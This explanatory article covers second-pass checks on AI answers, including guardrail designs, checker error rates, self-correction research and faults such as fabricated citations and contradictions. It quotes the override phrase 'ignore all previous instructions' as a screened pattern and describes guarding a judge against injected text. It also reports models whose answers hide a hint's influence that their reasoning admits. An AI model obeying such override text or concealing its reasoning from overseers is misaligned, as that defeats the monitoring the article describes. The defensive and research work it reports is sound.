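# Checking an AI system's answer a second time before it is released

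## What a second check is and where it takes place

Many AI products place other software between a language model and the person using it. (A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue a piece of writing.) This software examines the request, may examine the model's draft, and in some systems examines the answer again in its final form. That last examination is the second check, or second pass. It examines the final output, which is the exact text, file or action about to reach a user or another program. The first pass consists of generating the answer and any checks on the request or the draft. The checker is whatever does the examining. "Release" here means handing over one answer, which a busy system may do thousands of times a day, rather than launching a new model.

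### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A small routine called the decoder then picks one token. That token is added to the text, and the step repeats.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example from customer support. The text so far is "refund order please", and each of four possible next tokens stands for an action the system could take: looking up the order (probability 0.637), escalating the case (0.202), asking for clarification (0.142) or denying the request (0.019). A decoder that always takes the most likely token looks up the order every time. Most systems instead sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. Here,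 sampling would lead to a different action in about 36 runs out of 100, including about two in which the system denies the request. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely tokens: at 0.5 the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869, and at 2 it falls to 0.453. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so one early difference can change everything after it.

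A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most likely token. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He gave an openly available model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

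The differences came from how the server handles requests. It processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size changes with the load and affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives very slightly different scores, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Code modified by He made all 1,000 answers identical, though in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26.

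A checker that is itself a language model can also give different results from one run to the next, so it may pass a borderline answer once and fail it the next time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) lists automated judging among the practices that wrongly assume a repeatable result. Hydari and Iqbal point to sources of variation outside the model: live databases, retrieved documents and tools that time out. A good answer yesterday is therefore only weak evidence that the same question will get a good answer today, which is the basic reason for checking each answer individually.

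### One answer, from request to release

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that order A173 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The system first checks the request for a card number or an attempt to override the system's instructions. If it finds neither, it fetches the order and the refund policy, and the model drafts a reply. A checker compares the draft with the policy, finds that it promises the refund in two days instead of ten, and sends it back for the model to revise. Ordinary software then puts the revised text into the shop's email template, adds the customer's name and attaches a return label. A second pass can examine the final output, including the label, only after this step, because the output doesn't exist until then. If the output passes, the system sends it.

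Few real systems have all of these stages. *ShopEase* (2026), a research design for customer support, runs each query through a guardrail (the developers' word for a check that runs as part of the system), gathers context in several steps, generates a response, and ends with a step named "reflection". OpenAI recommends guardrails on the input to block disallowed requests, and on the output to "validate or redact the final output before it leaves the system". LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a checking feature in software that relays requests to models, can run before, during or after the model's work. It judges the request when it runs before or during that work, and examines the answer only when it runs afterward.

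The final output may also be an action, such as paying a refund. Checking the email that announces the refund is too late if the money has already been sent. Conductor's *Agent Guardrails* therefore puts the critical check for anything that changes the outside world on the input to the tool (a program the model can call), before the tool runs. Streaming an answer word by word also makes it impossible to check the whole answer before the user sees any of it. As Netresearch's *ADR-086* (2026) acknowledges, a check on the whole text can then record a fault but cannot take the words back.

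### Two documented designs

Conductor is an open-source workflow engine, software that runs a series of tasks in order and records each result. Its *LLM with Guardrails* gives a complete working definition of a checked answer, starting with the check that uses the fewest resources.

A pattern screen first searches the request for sixteen-digit numbers that look like payment card numbers, for national identity numbers, and for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". This check is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same result for the same text, and it uses no model. A small language model then checks whether the operator's policy permits the request. It is instructed not to answer the request. If the policy permits the request, a larger model writes a draft, and the small model audits the draft against the policy. If the draft fails, the small model must give a specific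 instruction for fixing it. The larger model makes only that change, and the small model audits the result. If the draft fails again, the run ends with a recorded error and no answer.

The judge of the draft never receives the customer's request. Conductor withholds it because a hostile request could contain text aimed at the judge. As a result, the judge can tell whether an answer breaks the policy but can hardly tell whether it answers the question.

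The design has two weaknesses that matter for a second pass. First, its pattern screen checks only the request, so if the model writes a card number into its answer, only a language model's judgement can stop the number from being released. This goes against Conductor's own advice to put hard rules in the pattern screen. Second, after a repair the workflow returns the original draft and the repaired text in separate fields, so a calling program that takes the wrong field will deliver the version that failed.

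Netresearch, a software company, had a different problem with where it placed the check. It makes an add-on that connects TYPO3, a system for managing websites, to language models. Netresearch's design record *ADR-085* (July 2026) put the check on each response in the outermost layer, just before the calling program received the text. By then, an inner layer had already saved the response in a cache for 24 hours. If a model repeated a password, the caller received a masked version, but the cache kept the password. The company corrected the record the next day and moved the check inside the storage layers. The move also fixed the retry function, which could otherwise have fetched the cached response again instead of a new one. A check before release therefore has to run before the text reaches any destination, including a cache.

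### What a checker can do, and what can be a checker

The TYPO3 design gives its checkers five possible verdicts, and most other systems use some subset of them:

- Allow: the output goes out unchanged.
- Redact: software masks or rewrites the offending part, such as an access key, and the rest goes out.
- Deny: the system withholds the answer and returns a refusal or an error.
- Retry: the system asks the model for another attempt and checks that one too. The TYPO3 design permits one retry.
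- Ask a person: the answer waits for a human decision.

Netresearch's *ADR-087* (2026) applies the same verdicts to requests, except for retry, which has no meaning before there is an answer.

An AI system can refer some cases to a person and still save staff time. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a working support system that acts only when its confidence is above a set threshold and otherwise passes the case to a human operator. In a live trial with about 15,000 customers in each group, operators' active time fell by 39% with no loss of support quality.

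LiteLLM can also log a failing verdict and release the answer anyway, which seems a sensible way to try out a new checker before letting it block answers. More worryingly, if the call to the judge fails or the verdict is unreadable, LiteLLM logs a warning and releases the answer. The user then can't tell an unchecked answer from an approved one. Conductor recommends logging passes as well as failures, because a log of failures alone can't show that a check has stopped rejecting anything.

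As for the checker, there are five main kinds:

- A fixed rule looks for a pattern or a required format.
- A program runs the output or compares it with records, for instance by executing code or looking up a refund amount in the order database.
- A trained classifier is a model that sorts text into set categories, such as hateful or not.
- A language model receives the output with a written policy and returns a verdict, usually with reasons.
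- A person can weigh a case that no written policy foresaw, but slowly.

A language model often gives its verdict as a score, and the weighting of that score affects which answers pass. In LiteLLM's sample configuration, helpfulness and correctness count for 60% of the total and tone for 40%, and the system blocks anything below 80 out of 100. An answer that scores 70 for helpfulness and correctness and 100 for tone gets 82, so it passes because of its tone.

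### The four outcomes of a check

An output is either sound or faulty, and the checker either passes it or flags it. (Sound and faulty are relative to some standard, such as the shop's refund policy, and a checker with the wrong standard can work perfectly and still approve bad answers.) That gives four outcomes:

| | Checker passes it | Checker flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound output | Sound and passed: a good answer goes out | Sound and flagged: a false alarm |
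| Faulty output | Faulty and passed: a miss, and the user gets the fault | Faulty and flagged: a catch |

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags, so the two rates have different denominators. According to Conductor, its card pattern will cause false alarms by matching some order numbers, and a customer with an ordinary question will then get an error.

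In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty. The checker flags 40 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 sound ones. Its catch rate is 40/50, or 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 19/950, or 2%. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 verdicts that are right, is 97.1%. A checker that passed every answer would have a catch rate of zero but still be 95% accurate.

Published results often give accuracy alone. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a support agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. The paper reports that the agent's input guardrails were over 98% accurate at detecting hate speech and attempts to hijack the model, and that its output guardrails were over 95% accurate at identifying invented content. These are good figures if about half the test cases were faulty. If only one in twenty was, the second figure would be weak evidence that the output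 guardrails work, because passing every answer would also be 95% accurate.

### Testing a model before launch

Companies also test whole systems before customers use them, and people easily confuse this with checking individual answers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank does it. When staff write a new version of a support agent's instructions, the bank tests it on real or simulated conversations, and language-model judges score the results. The bank releases the new version only if it does at least as well as the current one, and then compares it with alternatives on live customers. For the agent that handles card deliveries, the share of cases resolved without a human rose by 29 percentage points over earlier versions, and the scores before launch correlated strongly with the results afterwards.

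So this kind of testing works, at least at Nubank. It evaluates a version of the system by averaging over many conversations, so it can show that a new version is better than the old one, but it can't stop an individual bad answer from the new version. A second check can stop that answer, though by itself it gives only a rough idea of how good the system is overall. The same language-model judge, with the same written policy, could do either job.

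The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in tests before deployment and worse in real conditions. This is another reason not to rely on launch tests alone. The report treats safeguards built into a model during training as a first line of defence, and the monitoring and filtering of a system in use as a second. Checks on individual answers belong to the second line.

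The checker needs its own test before launch. Conductor recommends trying each guardrail on a case that should pass and one that should fail, and confirming that a blocked output cannot reach the caller by any path.

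## Why a second look can find what the first one missed

In many systems the same language model writes an answer and then checks it. The check can help even though a model that can recognize a fault could presumably have avoided it. First, the checker has the actual answer to examine. Second, checking an answer can take less work than producing one. Third, the checker has only one task and can do further reasoning on it. Researchers have tested all three reasons and found that each fails in some settings.

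### The checker has the actual answer

Before the model replies, a checker can only estimate how likely the reply is to be right. Suppose the online shop's model gives the right refund period in 90 of every 100 replies to the same question. The best estimate beforehand is a 90% chance for every reply, including the ten that will be wrong. Once the replies are written, a checker can compare the refund period in each one with the policy and identify the ten wrong ones.

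*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, distinguishes two estimates of the chance that a model's answer is right. Let x be the request, z the model's reasoning and ŷ its answer, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate before generation is P(c = 1 | x), which uses only the request. The estimate afterward is P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), which also uses the reasoning and the answer. This extra information could only help an ideal checker.

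Real models also judge their chance of being right better after answering than before, though usually not by much. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate that chance at both points. The estimates can be scored by how often a right answer gets a higher estimate than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Claude's score on mathematics rose from 50% to 79%. Most of the other gains were between one and four percentage points, which is within the variation between runs, and Claude's score on logic questions fell from 77% to 70%. The gains may be small partly because a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to what it has computed. In five open models, simple classifiers that Kale trained on the internal activations after answering beat the stated estimates by 7 to 15 points.

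An estimate made before the model answers is faster. For one small model, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports 25 to 44 milliseconds, compared with tens or hundreds of seconds when the model had to write its answer first. The early estimate is therefore useful for deciding whether to look something up, but it gives every answer to the same question the same score.

### Checking can take less work than producing

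Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trial division means trying 23 primes, from 2 to 83. Checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the search becomes enormous, but the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone with a checker can also produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between producing an answer and checking one is the time the search takes.

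Recalling an obscure fact, such as the winning lottery numbers on some date in 2004, involves no such search. A model that never learned the numbers can't work them out or recognize them.

Researchers call the difference between how well a model checks and how well it produces the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a formal definition. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f on some task, and let g be a checker. Then

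gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where "filtered by g" means keeping the answers that g rates well. In the invented example of 1,000 answers above, the checker passed 931 sound answers and 10 faulty ones. Accuracy among the passed answers is 931/941, or 98.9%, against 95% for all of them, so the gap is 3.9 points.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from open models of the time and had each model check its own answers. On trivia questions, keeping only the answers a model approved raised accuracy by less than one point, even for the largest Qwen-2 model, which answered 41% correctly. That model solved only 9% of small Sudoku puzzles, but the same filtering added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing on Sudoku, which suggests they couldn't carry out the check even though its rules are simple.

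Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate the result for facts in *The Future of Facts*. They tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognize facts that the training data probably covered very little, and could do both for facts it probably covered a lot. For facts in between, they were better at recognizing the right answer than producing it. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

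However, those wrong scores were altered versions of the right ones. A model checking its own answer has to reject a mistake it already found likely enough to write, which is probably harder. This may be part of why Song and colleagues found so little when they tested models on their own answers.

Davidson and colleagues also trained open models on invented facts and then changed some of those facts. The models learned to give the new answers but still accepted the old ones. A checker that relies on memory could therefore approve a refund policy that the shop has replaced.

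### One task and a new allowance of reasoning

A reply to a customer has to be accurate, complete, polite and in the right format all at once. A checker can examine these one at a time, and there is fairly good evidence that this helps. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models proofs of competition problems that human experts had already graded. With general instructions to judge the proof, a checker sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled in a missing step without reporting that it was missing.

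The researchers then used an AI coding agent to search for narrower instructions. One was to repair the proof and fail it if the repair was substantial. With twelve such instructions together, one mid-sized open model found 137 of 140 errors, compared with 108 using only the strictest one. The narrow checks also raised false alarms on as many as 37% of correct proofs. To limit these, Naik and colleagues ran a mix of twelve general and narrow checks and accepted a proof if at least eight passed it. This improved balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of sound and faulty proofs judged correctly) by up to nine points over a single general check.

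The evidence for extra reasoning is more mixed. In the proof study, higher reasoning effort made verdicts more consistent across repeated runs. On Davidson and colleagues' factual questions, it did not improve checking overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. The difference makes sense if extra reasoning helps only when the checker has something to work out.

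### A second look with nothing new

In the cases so far, the checker has had a finished answer, an easier task or a narrower question. A model that is simply asked to reconsider may have none of these advantages. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models that are long obsolete. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, its accuracy rose to 97.5%. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on that kind of help.

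*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent test, and it compares models with people under the same instructions. In the first pass, a person or model answers a question. In the second, they see the question again with an earlier answer and no other information, and decide whether to keep or change that answer. The earlier answer may be their own, another person's or another model's.

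There were three tasks. The first was to guess the rating from 1 to 10 that went with each of 908 film reviews. The second, MalAlgoQA, had 709 mathematics questions, each with a selected answer that might be wrong, and the task was to pick which of four explanations led to it. The third, TISER, had 250 questions about the order of events. The human participants were crowd workers without special expertise, with up to five for each item. Tao and colleagues measured the change between passes as

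gain = (second score − first score) / |first score| × 100%

with the sign arranged so that a positive gain is always an improvement. For the film ratings the score is the average squared error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rose from 1.594 to 2.058, a gain of −29.2%. These are the gains when each model revised its own answers, with the average for the human participants:

| | Film ratings | MalAlgoQA | TISER |
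|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −5.1% | −1.0% | +1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −11.5% | 0.0% | −1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −29.2% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| GPT-4o | −14.8% | −1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.4% | +0.6% | −3.0% |
| Human average | +17.8% | +6.0% | +4.7% |

People improved on all three tasks and no model did. The average person started with a worse score than any model on the film ratings and so had more room to improve, but the three best participants also cut their error by a quarter.

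The researchers also ran each model ten times to compare revising with answering again from scratch. Revising was worse for all five models on film ratings and made little difference on the other tasks. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly, but in their results Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, scoring 54.8% on TISER when it revised and 53.0% when it answered from scratch.

A further experiment separated finding an error from fixing it. On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect mistakes. Tao and colleagues then told each model only whether its answer was right or wrong. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers but fixed only 17% to 41% of the wrong ones. Guessing among the three remaining choices would have fixed 33%. A check can therefore help stop a bad answer even if the model can't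 fix it.

The wording of the second request explains some of the harm. The model had to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged it to disagree. When Tao and colleagues asked for changes only where the model could identify a specific error, the film ratings still got worse, but by less.

### Do newer models do better?

All five of those models date from 2024 or January 2025. In an appendix, Tao and colleagues repeated the MalAlgoQA test on two later models. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. These are small losses on one task, and GPT-5-mini had little room to improve.

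*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found gains in newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5, again with no outside feedback. On a task that is hard to do but easy to check, setting a list of variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds, a second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 76% to 94%, and across all models the second pass spoiled at most 2.1% of answers. Gains on general reasoning and expert knowledge were smaller and less consistent. In a word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. The study did not compare revision with using the same amount of computation on fresh attempts, so some of the gains might have come from the extra computation.

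I think these results correct Tao and colleagues' explanation that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer without outside information.

A request to factor 8,051 already determines the answer, and multiplying the proposed factors will expose a wrong one. If the first pass missed the factors, it did too little work, and a second pass can do the rest.

Even so, a second look does not always improve accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, examined 29 open models, many of them small or old. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on reading questions and for 10 of 28 on school mathematics. One small Llama model gained 25.5 points on the mathematics questions, even though revision made 19% of its initially correct answers wrong.

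### Reflection within a single answer

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often seem to check themselves as they work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this checking achieves. They took 3,427 pieces of working from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems and marked every point where the model reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

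More than 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and in most cases under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The second figure is low partly because many first answers were already right, so the change in accuracy is a fairer measure. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models are now over a year old, and the study didn't test a separate checker, but its results suggest that a long stretch of apparent self-checking in the first pass is a poor substitute for a separate check.

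### What a useful check needs

To find what the first pass missed, a second check needs new information or a new way of looking at the answer. New information could be the order record, the current policy, or the result of running a program or recalculating a spreadsheet. A new way of looking could be a narrower question, a test that wasn't part of the first pass, or a different model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found little benefit when models checked their own solutions and more when they checked solutions from another model family.

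Repeating the same check is weaker than running a different one, because it only averages out random error. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more samples can leave a shared systematic error unchanged. If a model has misread "ten working days" as "ten days", asking it five times will probably produce the same mistake five times.

Having the actual answer helps most when the same request can produce both good and bad answers and the checker has something to compare them with. The generation-verification gap helps when testing an answer is easier than finding one and the checker can test reliably, or when the model has only partly learned a fact. Having a single task helps when the question is specific enough to direct the checker to the fault, and extra reasoning helps when there are steps to work through. Comparing the date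 promised in the shop's refund email with the policy meets these conditions well, while asking the same model whether the email is good meets hardly any of them.

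## Faults that can be seen only in a completed answer

Every sentence in a report may be sound even if the report ends 300 words short of its required length. A checker can't be sure of that fault until the report ends. Other faults are mismatches between two things, such as a claim and its source, or a model's reasoning and its conclusion. A checker can find those as soon as both exist, sometimes well before the answer is complete.

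### Requirements on the whole text

A request may set a word count, list the sections an answer must contain, or require a format that another program can read. Models often miss a required length because they don't accurately track how much they have written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that three small open models made larger errors in estimating their output length as the texts got longer.

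In *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models follow length instructions, only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently reached the longest target, 8,192 words. But the result depends on the task. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5,584 and Grok-4 averaged 2,765. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

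Required elements can also be missing. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models researched questions on the web and wrote reports with citations. GPT-5.4 produced valid citations every time, while three open models did so for only 17% to 40% of questions. An answer can also include more than was specified. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes an AI-written memo about the retailer Home Depot whose table lists 13 metrics, although the specification was six to eight.

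Deterministic checks are enough for all of this, because a program can count words and rows, look for each heading and try to parse the format. A check of the request can catch a requirement that the model cannot meet, such as a length beyond its maximum output. A check of a partial draft can catch a draft that exceeds an upper limit, so it could have stopped the Home Depot table at the ninth row. It can't show that something is missing, because the model might still write it.

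### Contradictions between distant parts

The Home Depot memo also contradicts itself. Its section on the latest quarter gives net sales of $39.7 billion for the whole company and then $52.8 billion for building materials alone. The three product lines in that section add up to $153.2 billion, close to the company's sales for the full year, so the model evidently mixed annual figures with quarterly ones. The memo then reports that decor sales fell 0.3% and, in the next sentence, that no listed driver declined.

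Luo and colleagues' verification program compared each of these claims with the company's documents and labelled none as contradicted. Checking every claim against a source therefore does not replace comparing the claims with one another.

Li and colleagues measured how often stories contradict themselves. Their checker, the language model o4-mini, picked out passages likely to conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each contradiction. It found about one contradiction for every 11 of GPT-5's stories and more than one for every three of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to a story's length, and they tended to appear around the middle. In the two open models the researchers examined for a cause, next-word predictions were less certain in the contradictory passages.

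These rates count only what o4-mini found, and language models are imperfect at finding such faults. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested the much older GPT-4o on a collection in which each faulty document had exactly one self-contradiction. GPT-4o caught about 79% of the contradictions, but its false-alarm rate was about 30%, which is too high for a check that blocks answers.

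Checking the request can't reveal a contradiction in the answer, because the model hasn't written it yet. The contradiction becomes detectable as soon as the second of the two conflicting statements appears in a partial draft, so checking a long story after each chapter would catch most contradictions before later chapters depend on them.

### Claims and citations that the sources do not support

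A model that writes a reference from memory can produce a plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. A program looked up every title in four indexes of published work. Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that the program could not find. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%.

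Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10%, partly because it declined to answer more than half the time. Of the references it did give, 21% were fabricated. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the others were invented. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 fabricated references in 53 published papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

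Web search reduces the problem but does not remove it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the links that ten models and research agents cited. Between 3% and 13% of the links did not work and had no record in a large archive of the web, so they had probably never existed. The researchers then gave three models a tool for testing links, and the share of broken links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the tool while still working on their answers, so correcting this fault does not require a second pass.

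A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In Onweller and colleagues' test, more than 94% of the leading models' links worked, but the cited page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. The low end may understate support, because the method applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. Letting the models do more research, by raising the limit on tool uses from 2 to 150, reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

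An earlier check can find an unsupported claim only if the claim is already there when the check is made. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced faults in finished reports back through research systems in which several AI agents search, take notes and write. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the faults began with the agent that assembles the final report. That agent's faults were statements its material did not support, which made up about 31% of all faults, and missing or incomplete citations. A perfect check of the notes would have prevented only about 15% of the faults. The tracing is approximate because it relied on a language model, whose verdicts exactly matched human annotators' verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

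### The investment memos

Luo and colleagues showed how a small rate of false claims affects a whole document. Four AI agents each wrote quarterly memos on each of 30 public companies from 2023 to 2025, for a total of 1,440 memos. For each memo, the agent had to use only the official documents it was given, such as the quarterly filing and the earnings release.

A tagging program extracted 77,272 claims from the memos' text and tables and labeled each by type, which determined how it was checked. The verifier looked up current figures in a store of facts from the documents, recalculated percentage changes, and searched the text for any cause that a memo gave. It used a piece of evidence only if the company, period, metric, accounting basis and units matched the claim.

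Each claim then received one of five labels: verified, partially verified, unverified, refuted, or not applicable (for opinions and disclaimers). A claim was labeled "refuted" only if evidence directly contradicted it, so a lack of evidence never counted as an error.

The verifier refuted 1,063 claims, or 1.4%. Yet 572 memos, or 40%, contained at least one. If each of a memo's n claims had the same independent chance p of being refuted, the probability of at least one refuted claim would be

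1 − (1 − p)^n

which grows quickly with n. The last column of this table applies the formula to each agent's averages:

| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% |
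| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% |

The observed rates are lower because errors cluster, especially in the memos from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Faulty Codex memos had three refuted claims on average, compared with about one and a half for the others. This is partly because the verifier counted an error each time it was repeated. For example, the Home Depot memo states in three sections that the company did not disclose its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gives it as 0.8%. False statements of this kind made up 132 of Codex's 402 refuted claims.

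Human reviewers examined 200 of the refuted claims and agreed with the verifier on 188, so false alarms inflate the 40% only slightly. The paper describes a similar review of claims labelled "verified", but the results are still blank placeholders, so the share of errors the verifier misses is unknown. The verifier's labels also seem not to be entirely consistent. In the Home Depot memo, it refuted the figure for sales per square foot twice in the text but labelled the same figure's row in the table "partially verified".

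An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found that some presented events from after the reporting period as established facts. The verifier often labelled such claims "unverified", even when a memo's whole outlook depended on them, because nothing in the documents contradicted them. The practitioner also found figures with the wrong sign or size, figures from the wrong row of a table, and confusion between similar concepts, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow.

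Luo and colleagues did not weight errors by importance, so a trivial slip and a wrong profit figure counted equally. They tested only one set of instructions in one field. They propose returning refuted claims to the agent for revision but did not test whether this reduces the number of faulty memos.

Checking each section as the agent wrote it could have caught most of the refuted claims, because that check needs only the claim and the documents. Almost none could have been caught by checking the request. Only a check of the complete memo can show whether any refuted claims remain.

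### An answer to a subtly different question

Suppose a customer asks whether the online shop will refund the delivery charge, and the reply instead explains when the shop refunds the price of the item. Every statement in the reply agrees with the policy, so a checker that sees only the reply and the policy, like the judge in Conductor's design, will pass it.

In mathematics, technically correct answers to a misread question can outnumber correct answers to the intended one. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 problems from a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 solutions that mathematicians graded as correct or incorrect, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had meant. The other 50 answered a different reading of it,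 often a trivial one.

The main cause was that the requests did not include the website's explanations of which of several valid definitions its technical terms follow. Checking each request beforehand to see which definition applied could have caught many of these faults. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the published problem was vague and the first AI solution settled one version of it. GPT-5.2 Pro received the intended version only after people on the website's forum had worked out what it was. Most everyday requests are less technical than these, so the rate of 50 in 63 is weak evidence about them.

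If a question can be stated formally, a program can check exactly whether the system has substituted a different one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 open problems and accepts a proof only if the statement it proves is identical to a trusted copy. The definitions behind the statement must be identical too, because a system could otherwise redefine a term to make the problem easy. *QED* (2026), a proof-writing system, also checks for substitution by comparing problem statements word by word.

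An exact comparison can't help if the trusted copy is wrong. For one problem, Feng and colleagues found that the website had accurately copied a statement that Erdős himself had got wrong.

For ordinary text, the checker needs the original request and has to work out which question the answer addresses. A partial draft is often enough if it begins by restating the question, but a model can also start answering a different question halfway through.

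### A conclusion that does not match the reasoning

A reasoning model can reason its way to one answer and then give another. One likely cause is training that rewards the model only for a correct final answer. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, studied this mismatch in small models that answer questions about images. They had GPT-5 extract the conclusion of the reasoning and compare it with the final answer. The two did not match in 8% to 16% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses, depending on the test.

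The measure also counts reasoning with no identifiable conclusion as a mismatch, which helps explain one smaller model's mismatch rate of 100% on a set of puzzles. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), another study of models that reason about images, found an explicit answer in only 34% of the reasoning it examined. In such settings, a checker often can't compare the answer in the reasoning with the final answer, because the reasoning doesn't state one.

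A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is also only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. When the two disagreed in Cao and colleagues' tests, the answer was right more often than the reasoning. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that departing from a draft can improve accuracy when the draft reaches a wrong conclusion. A mismatch is therefore a better reason to examine an answer further than to reject it.

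Sometimes the visible reasoning does not lead to the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classified 697 wrong answers to questions that asked for a whole number. In 434 of them (62%), the number could not have come from the visible reasoning. Some of that reasoning contained no arithmetic, and some consisted only of approval for a number that had appeared before any counting began. For some commercial models, the visible reasoning is only a summary of hidden reasoning, so the summary may also cause a mismatch.

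An answer can also leave out something important that appears in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 0.5%, it acknowledged the hint only in its answer. A checker that reads only the answer would miss most of these cases.

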